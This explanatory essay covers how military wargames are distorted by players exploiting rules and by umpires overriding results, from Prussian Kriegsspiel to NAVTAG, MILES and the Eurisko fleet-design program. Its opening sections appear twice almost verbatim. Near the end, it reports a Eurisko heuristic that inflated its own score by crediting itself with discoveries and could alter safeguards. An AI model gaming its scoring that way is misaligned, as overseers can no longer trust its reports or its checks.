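# Wargame players who exploit the rules and umpires who overrule the results

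## How a wargame decides who wins

A wargame is a model of warfare in which people on opposing sides make decisions that change what happens next. No real forces take part. An exercise does use real troops, headquarters or equipment, though organisers sometimes link it to a computer simulation. Armies and navies have used wargames since the nineteenth century to train officers, compare weapons and test plans before carrying them out.

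Combat in a wargame is simulated, so someone has to decide its results. Wargamers call this adjudication, and they do it with fixed rules, dice, a computer, human judgement or some mixture of these. The results can be distorted in two ways. A player can win with a rules exploit, a move that the game permits and rewards but that would fail, or that commanders would forbid, in the situation the game represents. The staff who run the game can also override a result they do not want by replacing it with another. How easily either happens depends a good deal on the method of adjudication.

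### One move, from order to announcement

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) catalogues the ways professional military games fail, drawing on the experience of designers at the US Naval War College and the research organisation CNA. It uses the usual colour code, in which one's own side is Blue, the opposing side is Red, and the control cell that runs the game is White. Blue always consists of players, while Red may be run by players or by the control cell. The members of the control cell, also called umpires or controllers, stand in for every headquarters above the players and every unit below them, so a Blue admiral who asks his government for permission to fire gets his answer from White.

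Before play starts, the designers write a scenario that sets out the situation, the forces and each side's goals. They also assemble the data and models used to calculate combat losses.

*A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) retells an example from Klemens Meckel, a Prussian officer who wrote about wargames in 1873. Three Red infantry platoons attack two Blue platoons, which hold a good defensive position on the far side of an open field. In the Prussian games of the time, the two sides sat in separate rooms. The Red player writes an order to attack and hands it to the umpire. The umpire checks that troops could cover the distance in the time available and moves the pieces on the map. He works out what Blue's rifles do to men without cover, and then what happens if the survivors reach Blue's line. Finally, he tells each side as much of the result as a commander in that position would know.

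The Red player plans his next order from that announcement, so a mistake or interference at any point carries over into everything that follows.

### The Prussian dispute over dice and judgement

The game that Meckel was criticising, Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), went back to Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, who presented it to the Prussian king in 1812. In 1824 his son replaced the special game board with a topographical map and added dice and tables of combat results. The umpire looked up the type and number of troops, the range and the terrain, threw the dice and read off the losses. According to Vego (2012) in *German War Gaming*, this let officers calculate the results of engagements precisely instead of debating them. Two umpires with the same position and the same throw will announce the same losses, so neither player can accuse them of favouritism.

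In Meckel's example, three Red platoons attack two. If Red loses a third of its men while crossing the field, the sides are equal in number when they meet, and the dice give Red a good chance of taking the position. Meckel thought this absurd, because the attackers would lose heart long before a third of them had fallen. The tables reduced a whole attack to one calculation that left out morale. He wrote that a young officer who learned war this way lived in "a world of illusions" that his first battle would destroy.

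A player who had studied the tables could order that charge on purpose. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* reports that as Kriegsspiel grew more competitive, many players began to "use (and abuse)" the rules to win, and lost sight of the military questions they had come to study. The account is short and names no particular game or player, so it is thin evidence of how common the habit was.

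Meckel wanted to keep the dice but give the umpire more control over them. After each round of fighting, the umpire would assess the situation and choose the odds for the next throw. As Red's losses mounted in the open field, he could lower its chances from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest". This was more realistic but slower, and slowness was already one of the main complaints about the game.

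Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a general staff officer, went much further in 1876 and threw out the dice, the tables and the detailed rules altogether. He took his method from the staff ride, in which officers travelled over real ground and commanded imaginary troops while an umpire decided the outcomes as he saw fit and gave his reasons afterwards. Under Verdy's system the umpire looks at three platoons in an open field and announces that the attack has failed. The older kind became known as rigid Kriegsspiel and Verdy's as free Kriegsspiel, and most later German games were free. (Historians disagree about where Meckel belongs. Vego counts him among the champions of the free game and Schuurman calls his game rigid, since it kept the dice and tables. They agree on what he proposed, which was a compromise.)

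Without tables to learn, players could not exploit them, but the outcome depended heavily on the umpire. The Spectator's *Kriegsspiel*, an 1884 review of the English translation of Verdy's book, observed that the umpires practically swayed the whole course of the game. They chose the starting positions, the forces and the information each side received, so they could tilt the result before anyone had given an order. The reviewer thought that "a good umpire is probably as rare as a good commander", and Verdy admitted that German officers often gave up the game because nobody in the garrison knew how to run it.

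The Naval Postgraduate School history describes two problems that developed over time. Players rarely challenged the first umpires, who had fought in the wars of the 1860s and 1870s, but later umpires had no such record to support their rulings. An umpire might also feel obliged to let a player of higher rank have his way. In a free game the umpire's opinion is the rule, so a player could win through rank, regardless of tactics, without breaking the rules.

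## How a wargame decides who wins

A wargame is a model of warfare in which people on opposing sides make decisions that change what happens next. No real forces take part. Armies and navies have used wargames since the nineteenth century to train officers, compare weapons and test plans. An exercise, by contrast, uses real troops, headquarters or equipment, though organisers sometimes combine it with a computer simulation.

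Combat in a wargame is simulated, so someone has to decide what its results would have been. Wargamers call this adjudication, and they do it with fixed rules, dice, a computer, human judgement or some mixture of these. Players and the staff who run the game can both distort the outcome. A player can win with a rules exploit, a move that the game permits and rewards but that would fail, or that commanders would forbid, in the situation the game represents. The staff can override a result they do not want by replacing it. How easily either happens depends a good deal on the method of adjudication.

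### One move, from order to announcement

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) catalogues the ways professional military games fail, drawing on the experience of designers at the US Naval War College and the research organisation CNA. It follows the usual colour code: Blue is one's own side, Red is the opposing side, and White is the control cell that runs the game. Players always play Blue, but either players or the control cell may play Red. Members of the control cell, also called umpires or controllers, stand in for the forces above and below the players, so a Blue admiral who asks his superiors for permission to fire gets his answer from White.

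Before play starts, the designers write a scenario that sets out the situation, the forces and each side's goals. They also assemble the data and models that will be used to calculate losses when forces clash.

*A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) retells an example from Klemens Meckel, a Prussian officer who wrote about wargames in 1873. Three Red infantry platoons face two Blue platoons, which hold a good defensive position on the far side of an open field. In the Prussian games of the time, the two sides sat in separate rooms. The Red player writes an order to attack and hands it to the umpire. The umpire checks that troops could cover the distance in the time available and moves the pieces on the map. He works out the effect of Blue's rifle fire on men without cover, and then what happens if the survivors reach Blue's line. He then tells each side as much of the result as a commander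 in that position would know.

The Red player plans his next order from that announcement, so a mistake or interference at any point affects everything that follows.

### The Prussian dispute over dice and judgement

The game that Meckel was criticising, Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), went back to Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, whose design the Prussian king introduced into his army in 1812. In 1824 Reisswitz's son replaced the special game board with a topographical map and added dice, which the umpire read against tables of combat results. The tables took account of the type and number of troops, the range and the terrain. *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012) explains that officers could now calculate the result of an engagement instead of debating it. This is an advantage because two umpires with the same position and the same roll of the dice will announce the same losses, and neither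 player can accuse them of favouritism.

In Meckel's example, three Red platoons attack two defending platoons. If Red loses a third of its men while crossing the field, the equivalent of two platoons arrives to fight two, and Red then has a good chance of taking the position on a roll of the dice. Meckel thought this quite unrealistic, because the attackers' morale would suffer long before one man in three had fallen. The rules reduced a whole attack to one calculation and skipped the steps in between. He wrote that a young officer who learned war this way lived in "a world of illusions" that real battle would destroy.

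A player who had studied the tables could order that charge on purpose. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* reports that as Kriegsspiel grew more competitive, many players began to "use (and abuse)" the rules to win, and neglected the military questions they were supposed to be studying. The account is short and names no game or player, so it is weak evidence of how common this was.

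Meckel wanted to keep the dice but give the umpire more control over them. After each round of fighting, the umpire would assess the situation and choose the odds for the next throw. As Red's losses mounted in the open field, for example, the umpire could lower its chances from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest". This was more realistic but slower, and slowness was already one of the main complaints about the game.

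Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a senior Prussian officer, went much further in 1876 and threw out the dice, the tables and the detailed rules altogether. He took his method from the staff ride, in which officers travelled over real ground and commanded imaginary troops while an umpire decided the outcomes as he saw fit and gave his reasons afterwards. Under Verdy's system the umpire can look at three platoons in an open field and announce that the attack has failed. The older kind became known as rigid Kriegsspiel and Verdy's as free Kriegsspiel, and most later German games were free. (Historians disagree about where Meckel belongs. Vego counts him among the champions of the free game, while Schuurman calls his game rigid, since it kept the dice and tables. They agree on what he proposed, which was a compromise.)

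Without the tables, players could no longer exploit them, and the result depended on the umpire. *Kriegsspiel*, The Spectator's 1884 review of the English translation of Verdy's book, observed that the umpires practically swayed the whole course of the game. They chose the starting positions, the forces and the information each side received, so they could influence the result before anyone gave an order. The reviewer thought that "a good umpire is probably as rare as a good commander", and Verdy admitted that German officers often gave up the game because nobody on the spot knew how to run it.

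The Naval Postgraduate School history describes two further problems with relying on umpires. Players rarely challenged the early umpires, who had fought in the wars of the 1860s and 1870s, but later umpires lacked that experience. An umpire might also feel obliged to give way to a player of higher rank. An officer who wins through rank has found a weakness in the adjudication, as has one who wins by memorising a table.

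### Computers, and the staff around them

A computer simulation applies rigid rules very quickly, but hardly anyone in the room has read them. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College gives an example in an essay that Weuve and colleagues print as an appendix. He and his colleagues were using the Rand Strategic Assessment System to adjudicate a large game for war college students, and Blue's air commanders kept complaining about the outcomes. After much digging, the staff found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. The figure apparently dated from some years before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and no update since had changed it.

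Red presumably benefited from that error without knowing about it. A player who discovers such an error by trial can exploit it, as one US naval officer did with his radars in NAVTAG, a computerised training game.

Umpires are still involved when a wargame uses a computer. They enter the players' orders and can set aside the computer's results. Rubel describes the "hand wave", in which umpires allow something that breaks the laws of physics or the rules of the game. For instance, they might let a brigade of marines join up with its stored equipment at sea, although nobody has shown that this is possible. He accepts some hand waves, such as those about equipment that does not exist yet, as long as the umpires record their assumptions. Without that record, an analyst cannot tell which events resulted from the players' decisions.

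Time limits also damage a game. Military games run for a fixed number of days, so a director who is behind schedule usually skips ahead, and the umpires assume what the players would have decided in between. Rubel says that the game then becomes a sort of story told by the umpires. This moves it away from free play, in which each side may choose its own actions and either side can win. The opposite extreme is scripting, in which organisers fix moves or results in advance.

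### What the game is for

Whether this matters depends on the wargame's purpose. Weuve and colleagues divide the stated aims of wargames into education and research. It helps to divide research further into analysis, which explores how a situation might develop or what a weapon might contribute, and concept testing, which tests a proposed plan or way of fighting.

A reset is an override that restores lost forces or an earlier position so that play can go on. Suppose that Red sinks Blue's aircraft carriers on the first morning of a five-day game, and the control cell puts them back. In a training game this may be sensible, because the staff officers came for five days of practice and carrying on does them little harm, as long as someone tells them that they lost their carriers and why. A reset is also acceptable in analysis if the report treats the remaining four days as a separate game that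 began from a different assumption. In a test of Blue's concept, however, the sinking may have shown that the concept fails, and any later success would depend on ships that Blue had lost. Control staff had to make this choice in Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise in which a Red attack sank much of a simulated Blue fleet.

In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, the report of a working group of experienced wargamers, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) call an event a wargame only if Blue can lose and Red can overcome the concept. Weuve and colleagues are stricter about what analysts can conclude from a Blue win. They think even a game that nobody has tampered with raises issues for further study, and they list the claim that a "game validated the concept" among the failures of analysis.

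Organisers have mixed these purposes from early on. Prussian designers told officers to play to learn rather than to win, yet the army increasingly used such games to test its plans. Before 1914 the German and Russian general staffs both used free Kriegsspiel to try out a clash like the one that soon took place in East Prussia, and they reached similar conclusions. According to Schuurman, writers have said Germany won at Tannenberg partly because its army prepared on the basis of those conclusions and the Russian army did not. An umpire's judgement, without dice, could therefore apparently produce a useful warning.

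### Written rules, unwritten rules and the people who break them

An exploit obeys the rules, but most people feel that it breaks something. To explain what, Weuve and colleagues borrow a distinction between three kinds of rules from *Rules of Play*, a game design textbook by Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman. Operational rules are the written guidelines players need in order to play. Constitutive rules are the formal structure underneath. Implicit rules are the unwritten ones about etiquette and fair play.

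Noughts and crosses shows how a game's written rules differ from its underlying structure and from the rules players take for granted. Its written rules tell two players to take turns marking a three-by-three grid until one of them has three in a row. In a game called 3-to-15, the players take turns claiming numbers from one to nine, and the first to hold three that add up to fifteen wins. The two games have the same structure despite their different written rules, because the nine numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square where every row, column and diagonal adds up to fifteen, and every winning set of three is one of those lines. In both games, everyone also understands that a losing player may not hold off defeat by refusing to take a turn, though no written rule forbids it.

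In Meckel's example, the written rules explain how to calculate losses. By that arithmetic, an attacker can charge across open ground, lose a third of his men and still arrive on even terms, which makes the charge worthwhile even though the rules never recommend it. A player who orders the charge for this reason follows every written rule but breaks the unwritten rule that an officer should command his pieces as he would command men who can die. In a computer wargame, the arithmetic is in the code, where the players, and often the umpires, can't see it.

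Salen and Zimmerman also sort players by their attitude to rules, and Weuve and colleagues carry the list over to military games:

- The standard player accepts the limits that the rules impose and has no great stake in the result.
- The dedicated player does the same with more zeal.
- The unsportsmanlike player wants to win badly enough to break the unwritten rules, but keeps to the written ones.
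- The cheater breaks the written rules in secret, and by hiding it admits that they have authority.
- The spoil-sport refuses to take the game seriously at all and may wreck it for everyone else.

Weuve and colleagues write that outright cheating is rare in professional games. They pay more attention to what they call a degenerative strategy, a way of playing that wins every time, usually because of a flaw in the design. The designer may have had good reason for the flaw, since every model has to simplify. Both dedicated and unsportsmanlike players use such strategies, so it is hard to tell them apart during a game. One officer may believe he has found a clever tactic while another knows he is exploiting a flaw, but both give the same orders.

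### A win nobody expected

Suppose the charge succeeds and Red takes the position. Blue may have left too few men there, in which case its plan needs changing. Or the plan may be sound, and the tables may not account for fear. The announced result is the same in both cases, so to find out which is true, someone has to review the events and judge whether each would have happened outside the game. Weuve and colleagues make the same distinction when they define a wargame's validity as the extent to which it represents real problems and not artificial ones generated only by the gaming environment.

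Rubel's air commanders blamed the simulation when they were losing, and they were right. If the staff had dismissed their complaint as an excuse, the students might have gone home believing that American aircraft were of little use after dark. A control cell can just as easily make the opposite mistake, by mistaking a real weakness for a quirk of the software and overriding the result.

Playtesting reduces the doubt about whether a surprising result comes from a flaw in the game, but cannot remove it. Downes-Martin and colleagues advise organisers to try to break the game beforehand and repair the weak points they find. The people who judge a surprising result are rarely indifferent to it. A sponsor who has paid for a large game to support a favoured concept has much more reason to look for flaws when Blue loses than when Blue wins. Rubel (2019), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, points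 out that the profession has no accepted criteria for deciding whether a game is fatally flawed, so the verdict on a prominent game is too often "the result of organizational politics".

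## Officers and soldiers who learned the training system's flaws

### A clock that gave away the attack

NAVTAG was a computerised game that the US Navy once used to train officers in fighting at sea. In a footnote, Weuve and colleagues describe an officer who kept his radars off until the computer changed from two-minute turns to 30-second turns. He knew from this that missiles were coming, so he switched the radars on and fired his own missiles to shoot them down.

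The trick works because an enemy with a suitable receiver can usually detect a radar's pulse from further away than the radar can detect him. The pulse weakens on its way to the enemy, and the echo that the radar listens for weakens again on the way back. A captain who switches on his radar therefore makes himself easier to find, but if he leaves it off, he may not notice an attack until it is too late to shoot back.

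The NAVTAG officer escaped this dilemma because the game switched to shorter turns once missiles were in the air. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 36 kilometres in two minutes. With turns that long, it could be most of the way to its target before the defender had a chance to give an order, which is presumably why the program shortened them. But the defender could see the change, so he could safely stay silent until the turns shortened, when he knew that his opponent had fired although none of his sensors had detected it.

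A captain at sea has no such clock. With his radars off, he may get a warning from a friendly aircraft or from a receiver that picks up the missile's homing radar, but it may come late or not at all. The enemy can also stage a false alarm to make him switch his radars on and reveal himself. If he waits for a signal as dependable as NAVTAG's, he may not know he is under attack until the missile arrives.

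Rubel argues that if a faulty display puts a Red unit in the wrong place, nobody can explain the error away afterwards as a Red deception, because the designers never put such a deception into the game. By the same standard, NAVTAG's clock was a defect, and its short turns cannot be excused as standing for a warning from outside the game, such as a satellite report. The clock could also mislead the other player if he did not know about it. He would see silent ships switch on their radars just in time and might conclude that surprise attacks do not work.

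The designers could have prevented the leak by using 30-second turns throughout, which would have required four times as many turns, or by sometimes shortening the turns when nothing was happening. An article published by CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, warns that designers of games that rely on large computer models may be tempted to arrange the turns around a model's running time, for example if it takes an hour to run.

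The footnote names no officer and gives no date or tally of wins. It is good evidence that the tactic existed, but not of how often it won.

### Lasers that stop at a bush

For more than four decades, armies have trained soldiers with the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System, or MILES, which Magnuson (2023) calls a more sophisticated version of laser tag in *Army to Replace ‘Laser Tag’ System for Soldier Training*. MILES puts a laser on each weapon and sensors on soldiers and vehicles. In a later version, MILES 2000, each pulse carries a code for the shooter and the type of weapon, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The target's equipment uses the code to determine whether a soldier is dead or wounded, or whether a vehicle has lost its radio, lost its ability to move or been completely disabled.

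MILES therefore determines casualties in the field, as dice and tables did in rigid Kriegsspiel. *Engagement Simulation*, an article advocating this kind of training, argues that objective scoring motivates trainees to perform their tasks as if the exercise were real. That works only if whatever protects a soldier from the laser would also protect him from a bullet.

In a MILES exercise, leaves and plasterboard stop a laser beam, though a bullet would go through them. *Idea 437* (2006), a blog post, quotes a RAND Corporation report that criticised the laser vests because they "equate concealment and cover". Concealment hides a soldier, while cover stops enemy fire. A thick bush provides both in the exercise but only concealment in battle. The report called this a dangerous lesson for ground forces, who sometimes did not know the difference to begin with.

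A soldier can pick up this habit without meaning to exploit anything. If he dives behind a bush and his alarm stays silent, he does the same next time. Switching off the sensors, however, is plainly cheating. The Firearm Blog reports that early versions could be turned off completely, but a hobby site is weak evidence, and the report doesn't show that soldiers turned them off to win.

The same blog post says that the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center, at Fort Polk, sometimes used paintball-like rounds instead of the laser equipment. These rounds behave more like bullets, but they do not gather the data on who hit whom that the laser equipment does.

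That record was also poor in practice. The Army opened its National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, in 1981, and used MILES in mock battles between visiting units and a resident enemy force. *National Training Center's Potential Has Not Been Realized*, a 1986 audit by the US Congress's General Accounting Office, found that the Army had spent about $76 million on instruments to record the battles. The Army's own analysts evaluated the data in 1984 and judged the digital tapes to be of negligible value for analysis. The instruments lost track of vehicles that moved along valleys and trenches, missed some shots and hits, and showed working vehicles as destroyed.

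An analyst needs to know where everyone was and who fired at whom to tell whether a platoon survived through good tactics or a quirk of the lasers, but the tapes were unreliable on both points. Thirteen years later, GAO's *Military Readiness* (1999) reported that the Army had never standardised the data from its training centres and did not know how much the exercises were improving its units. The Army had no dependable way to measure how often the flaw in the lasers decided a battle, although the flaw itself is easy to demonstrate.

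If anyone benefited from knowing the system's flaws, it was probably the roughly 1,500 soldiers who served permanently at Fort Irwin as a simulated Soviet regiment. They had far longer to learn the flaws than visiting units, which came for 14 days of exercises. Visitors who lost because of those flaws could easily have credited Soviet tactics. This is inferred from how the training was arranged and is not a documented practice.

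### Staffs and the simulations they fight

Commanders and their staffs also train against computers. They work in a command post and send orders to controllers, who enter them into a battle simulation and turn its output into military reports. In *Design of Battle Simulations for Command and Staff Training*, Solick and Lussier (1988) summarised ten years of Army Research Institute research on these exercises and warned that poor decisions sometimes succeed in a simulation and good ones sometimes fail.

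One reason was the "firepower score", which some simulations used to calculate losses. It rates a unit's ability to cause casualties without allowing for how well each weapon works against each kind of target. Suppose a machine gun earns one point and an anti-tank missile launcher ten. Fifty machine guns then count for as much as five launchers, even against tanks whose armour no machine gun can pierce. A staff that noticed this error in its simulation could send riflemen against armour and expect to win. MILES avoided the error because its codes prevent a rifle from killing a tank.

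Officers found such flaws more easily when scenarios were repeated. According to Solick and Lussier, writing a new scenario took so much expert labour that most staff training relied on a few well-known ones. An officer who had met a scenario before could prepare for an attack that his intelligence reports had not yet revealed. The Strategy Bridge's *Train Like You Fight and the Command Post Exercise* makes a similar complaint about exercises for senior headquarters, comparing the opposition to "pop-up targets on timers". A staff can do well against such an opponent by learning when it will act.

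A staff can also do well by ignoring whatever the software leaves out. Kay (2021), in *Fighting Wars in Warfighters*, advises staffs preparing for a Warfighter, the US Army's main training exercise for divisions and corps. He observes that the strategic background usually ends up on an introductory slide that people often ignore. Weuve and colleagues describe how players can then win the battle in front of them by starting a global war, because the designers thought the rule against it was too obvious to state.

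These weaknesses gave staffs plenty to exploit, but that does not prove that many did so on purpose. Controllers stood between the staff and the computer, so officers could usually discover a flaw only by noticing which orders turned out well. This may have shaped their habits in much the same way as deliberate exploitation. Weuve and colleagues write that models draw players towards the parts of war that the models represent well and away from the rest. In a study of 12 battalion staffs that Solick and Lussier cite, the commanders and the operations, intelligence and fire support officers got effective training from the ARTBASS simulation, but the personnel officers reported that they had learned little about any of their objectives.

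Scores can mislead a staff in the same way. Solick and Lussier cite research from 1983 that compared common battle statistics with experts' judgements of whether units had accomplished their missions. Only one of the statistics, which compared the forces each side had left, accounted for a significant part of the experts' judgements. The ratio of enemy to friendly losses did not. A staff ordered to delay an enemy can improve that ratio by retreating before it has caused any delay. A later formula added the territory lost, the length of the delay and the accuracy of the staff's intelligence estimates, and it predicted the same experts' judgements of new exercises extremely well.

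Rubel gives two accounts of what players learned from flawed games. In the essay that Weuve and colleagues print, he recalls a large game in which several simulations fed a shared map of the battle. The software sometimes used one symbol for a whole group of Red units, and nobody had told the players. The umpires also fell behind, so units that Blue had destroyed stayed on the map while text messages reported them gone. Blue's commanders decided to stop trusting the map altogether. This was sensible within the game, but it didn't show whether they should trust such a map in war.

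The other case is the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, in which Blue had to act fast at the brink of war or suffer terrible casualties. Rubel explains that the control cell played Blue's national leaders and the game's directors pressed it for quick decisions. The cell gave permission to attack so readily that Blue struck first and won decisively. The players benefited from this loophole but had not gone looking for it. The organisers concluded that computer networks were valuable because they sped up command. Rubel thinks the political side of the game was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

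### When losing players complain

Players are much more likely to report a flaw that makes them lose than one that helps them win. The outdated rule that weakened Blue's aircraft at night in the Rand Strategic Assessment System (RSAS) came to light because the players it hurt complained. The NAVTAG officer had no comparable reason to report the clock. If the RSAS error had instead made Blue's aircraft too effective at night, the students would probably have ordered more night raids without complaining.

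Rubel was uneasy about the decisions other people had based on RSAS during the years when the error was in the code. He explained that the error survived because programmers seldom start from scratch, so an old assumption can pass from version to version while everyone improves other parts. The same can happen in any large simulation. Weuve and colleagues warn that when nobody can see how a model works, players may disbelieve correct results and controllers may believe wrong ones.

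Complaints are still poor evidence by themselves. Rubel describes players who "fight the scenario", objecting to the story or the forces to have an excuse if they lose. War on the Rocks' *Wargaming Lessons from Exercise Sea Dragon* draws the lesson from a Marine Corps wargame tournament that players should question their own assumptions before they blame the simulation. That is good advice for a team in the middle of a game, which can change its plan but not the code. The staff who run the game can look up the rule behind a disputed result and compare it with what the equipment does, as Rubel's colleagues eventually did. This is worth doing when players complain that particular aircraft do badly at particular hours, but staff cannot check a general feeling that the computer is unfair.

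### Does finding loopholes train ingenuity?

A defender of the NAVTAG officer might say that he did what good commanders do. He noticed a pattern that others had missed, worked out what it meant and used it to win. Officers who always play the way a game's designers expect may also be predictable to an enemy.

A trick learned in training can also be useful in combat, depending on why it works. In a MILES exercise, a soldier can avoid being hit by keeping a ridge between himself and the enemy or by lying behind a bush. The ridge would stop bullets as well as lasers, so learning to use it will help keep him alive. Learning to rely on the bush could kill him, because it blocks the laser but wouldn't stop a bullet. If the exercise is scored only by hits, both methods get the same score.

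The NAVTAG case is less clear-cut, because the habit of looking for indirect signs is valuable at sea. If an enemy always switches on a certain radar before firing, captains can use that as a warning, much as the officer used the clock. But the enemy can hide or fake the radar signal if he suspects he is being watched, whereas the officer's opponent in NAVTAG had no control over the length of the turns. The officer could therefore rely on the trick every time, and got no practice in judging whether a sign was genuine, which is the hardest part of reading an enemy. The trick also deprived him of practice in deciding when to risk using his radars.

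Rubel observes that players take more risks than they would in war, partly because no one dies and partly because the game has a fixed end. A commander who knows that play stops on Friday may look daring when he fires his last missiles on Thursday night, but in a real war he would need some of them on Saturday.

An instructor who spots an exploit can still use it by asking the player why it worked and whether it would work against a real enemy. To do this, he has to look beyond the result. Solick and Lussier proposed that the computer flag signs of poor planning, such as a staff sending supplies through its own minefield or cancelling an air strike because its own smoke hides the target. A reviewer could then raise the mistake even if the staff won the battle.

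This skill is most directly useful for testing games. Someone who can infer an attack from the length of a turn is well suited to looking for similar leaks of information before the players arrive. The NAVTAG officer's last posting before he retired was to the War Gaming Department of the Naval War College.

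## Eurisko: a program that won a fleet-design tournament

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won a wargame tournament in 1981 with a fleet designed by Eurisko, a program he had written. Eurisko had tested the fleet in thousands of simulated battles beforehand. Unlike the NAVTAG officer, who learned his trick by playing, Lenat had never played the tournament game or seen anyone play it. Most of the evidence about what happened comes from Lenat himself, especially his *EURISKO* (1983).

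### A trillion credits to spend

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. More than a hundred pages of rules set out what each choice cost and what it did. Thicker armour, for example, protects a ship but makes it less agile and so easier to hit. Two players then fought a battle between their fleets with dice and tables, much as in rigid Kriegsspiel. They had few tactical decisions to make, because the fleet designs had usually settled the result.

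Players could vary about 50 features of each ship, with roughly ten options for each. That allows about 10⁵⁰ different ships, far too many for any computer to test one by one. The game's designers had built a mathematical model of it, which convinced them that the best fleet was about 20 enormous ships. Most entrants brought similar fleets to the tournament.

### How Eurisko designed a fleet

Lenat began by typing in 146 concepts, from "weapon" and "damage" to particular kinds of gun. Eurisko stored each concept as a record that included a score for how useful it was. The energy gun started with 500 points out of a possible 1,000. Dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to stop energy guns altogether. Almost every later design had that armour, so ships with energy guns kept losing and the gun's score fell to 100.

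The program also had heuristics, or rules of thumb, for changing designs. It started from a conventional fleet of 20 large ships that Lenat supplied, altered the number, size or weapons of the ships, and discarded any fleet that broke the rules. Then it simulated a battle between two fleets, which took two to 30 minutes.

After each battle, Eurisko compared the winner with the loser and wrote several new rules, each of which would have picked the winner. If the winning fleet had more ships and thicker armour, one rule might favour numbers and another armour. The program checked both rules against its records of earlier battles. If both passed, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the other, and made them fight. Eurisko changed its fleet designs at random at first, but these rules increasingly guided the changes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984),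 which is based partly on an interview with Lenat, puts the total at some 10,000 battles over several weeks.

Eurisko stored heuristics in the same kind of record as guns and ships, so one heuristic could alter another or create a new one. In a companion paper, Lenat describes a very general heuristic for records with two entries of the same type, which was to study what happens when the two are equal. From this Eurisko derived a narrower heuristic, which was to give an operation the same thing for both inputs. In fleet design, where carriers bring fighters to the battle, that suggests a fighter that is its own carrier. The fighter had just enough equipment to reach the battle, and then discarded it. The design was so effective that the organisers banned it. However, Lenat admits that Eurisko first found it more or less by accident and did not rate it highly, so his account of the derivation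 is at least partly hindsight.

Because Eurisko's heuristics could rewrite the program, they could also corrupt its scores. One new heuristic quickly reached 999 points. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could alter any safeguard he added to the program, so he moved some of the code to a protected area. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes such heuristics as parasitic because they captured the criterion used to score them. Eurisko therefore exploited its own scoring as well as Traveller's rules, and later learning agents had the same problem.

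Lenat ran the program overnight. Each morning he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked.

### The fleet of 1981

Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, which are listed in full in Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a wargame hobbyist's blog post. Seventy-five were identical missile carriers, slow and very heavily armoured, built inside hollowed-out asteroids, which made cheap hulls. A post in the Traveller forum thread *Trillion Credit Squadron* explains that they had room for so much armour because they kept the fuel for travelling between stars in external drop tanks. According to the list, each ship's tanks held ten times as much fuel as the ship itself.

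In a typical battle the opponent had 20 ships, each with one huge gun. In the first exchange of fire he sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost five of his own. Eurisko lost more ships, but they were less than a sixth of its fleet, while he lost a quarter of his. After four exchanges he had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. Eurisko's losses did not weaken it in the next match, because the tournament restored the winner's fleet to full strength.

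Some designs depended on details of how the rules calculated damage. Most of Eurisko's ships carried a single laser among their 50 or so groups of weapons. The laser was there only to absorb a hit that might otherwise have damaged something useful.

The rule for casualties among the crew was stranger. A hit reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship. (Lenat does not say which fleet these ships belonged to. The 1981 list gives the main ships a crew of 131 and shows no ship with 101.)

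The fleet also included a tiny craft that was almost impossible to hit. In one simulation, a side lost everything except a small, very agile lifeboat, and the enemy fired at it round after round without effect. The rules let players withdraw damaged ships from the front line and repair them, so a losing player could put the tiny craft in front, repair everything else behind it and start the battle again, as many times as he needed to win.

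Eurisko then searched for a ship that could destroy such a craft, in case an opponent had one. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with the best available targeting computer and one enormous weapon. Most players ignored this weapon because its beam glanced off heavy armour, but it was very easy to aim.

These special ships stayed out of the fighting until the last round. Lenat's opponent in the final also had a heavily armoured fleet with few large weapons, but he had no fast ships and nothing that could kill one. Lenat explained the repair trick to him. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered without fighting.

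Lenat wrote that the victory made Eurisko the ranking player in the United States. That claim may be too strong, since Hobby Pages reports two other Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments in 1981, with different winners and no play-off between the three.

### New rules and new loopholes

The organisers let the 1981 result stand and changed the rules for the next year. A draft of possible changes, dated February 1982, survives among Lenat's computer files at Stanford. In the draft, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) observes that the prizes had gone to "Rocks" instead of the shiny wedge-shaped warships many people expected. His concerns went beyond one competitor and included missiles that weighed nothing and never ran out, and some games that had gone on for over 400 turns without a result.

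Several of Housman's proposals deal with tricks that Eurisko had used. A ship was impossible to hit when adjustments for factors such as agility raised the required score beyond what two dice could roll. Housman suggested that a double six should always hit a fighter, which would give even the worst shot one chance in 36. He wanted to abolish repairs, which he called unrealistically rapid. He also wanted to stop designers from buying weapons merely to exploit the way the rules applied damage.

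These loopholes were difficult to close without opening others. A commentator who signed as BE pointed out that one of Housman's new tactical rules might let a player hide a huge warship between two fighters.

The draft does not show which changes the organisers adopted, but Lenat describes some of them. The organisers banned repairs, which left the tiny craft with little purpose. They also made swapping a damaged ship for a fuel tender take longer from 1982. Each fleet had to keep tenders behind the battle line, and Lenat had used warships as tenders and swapped them for damaged ships from the front. The 1981 rules plainly allowed this, though other players had done it only in desperation.

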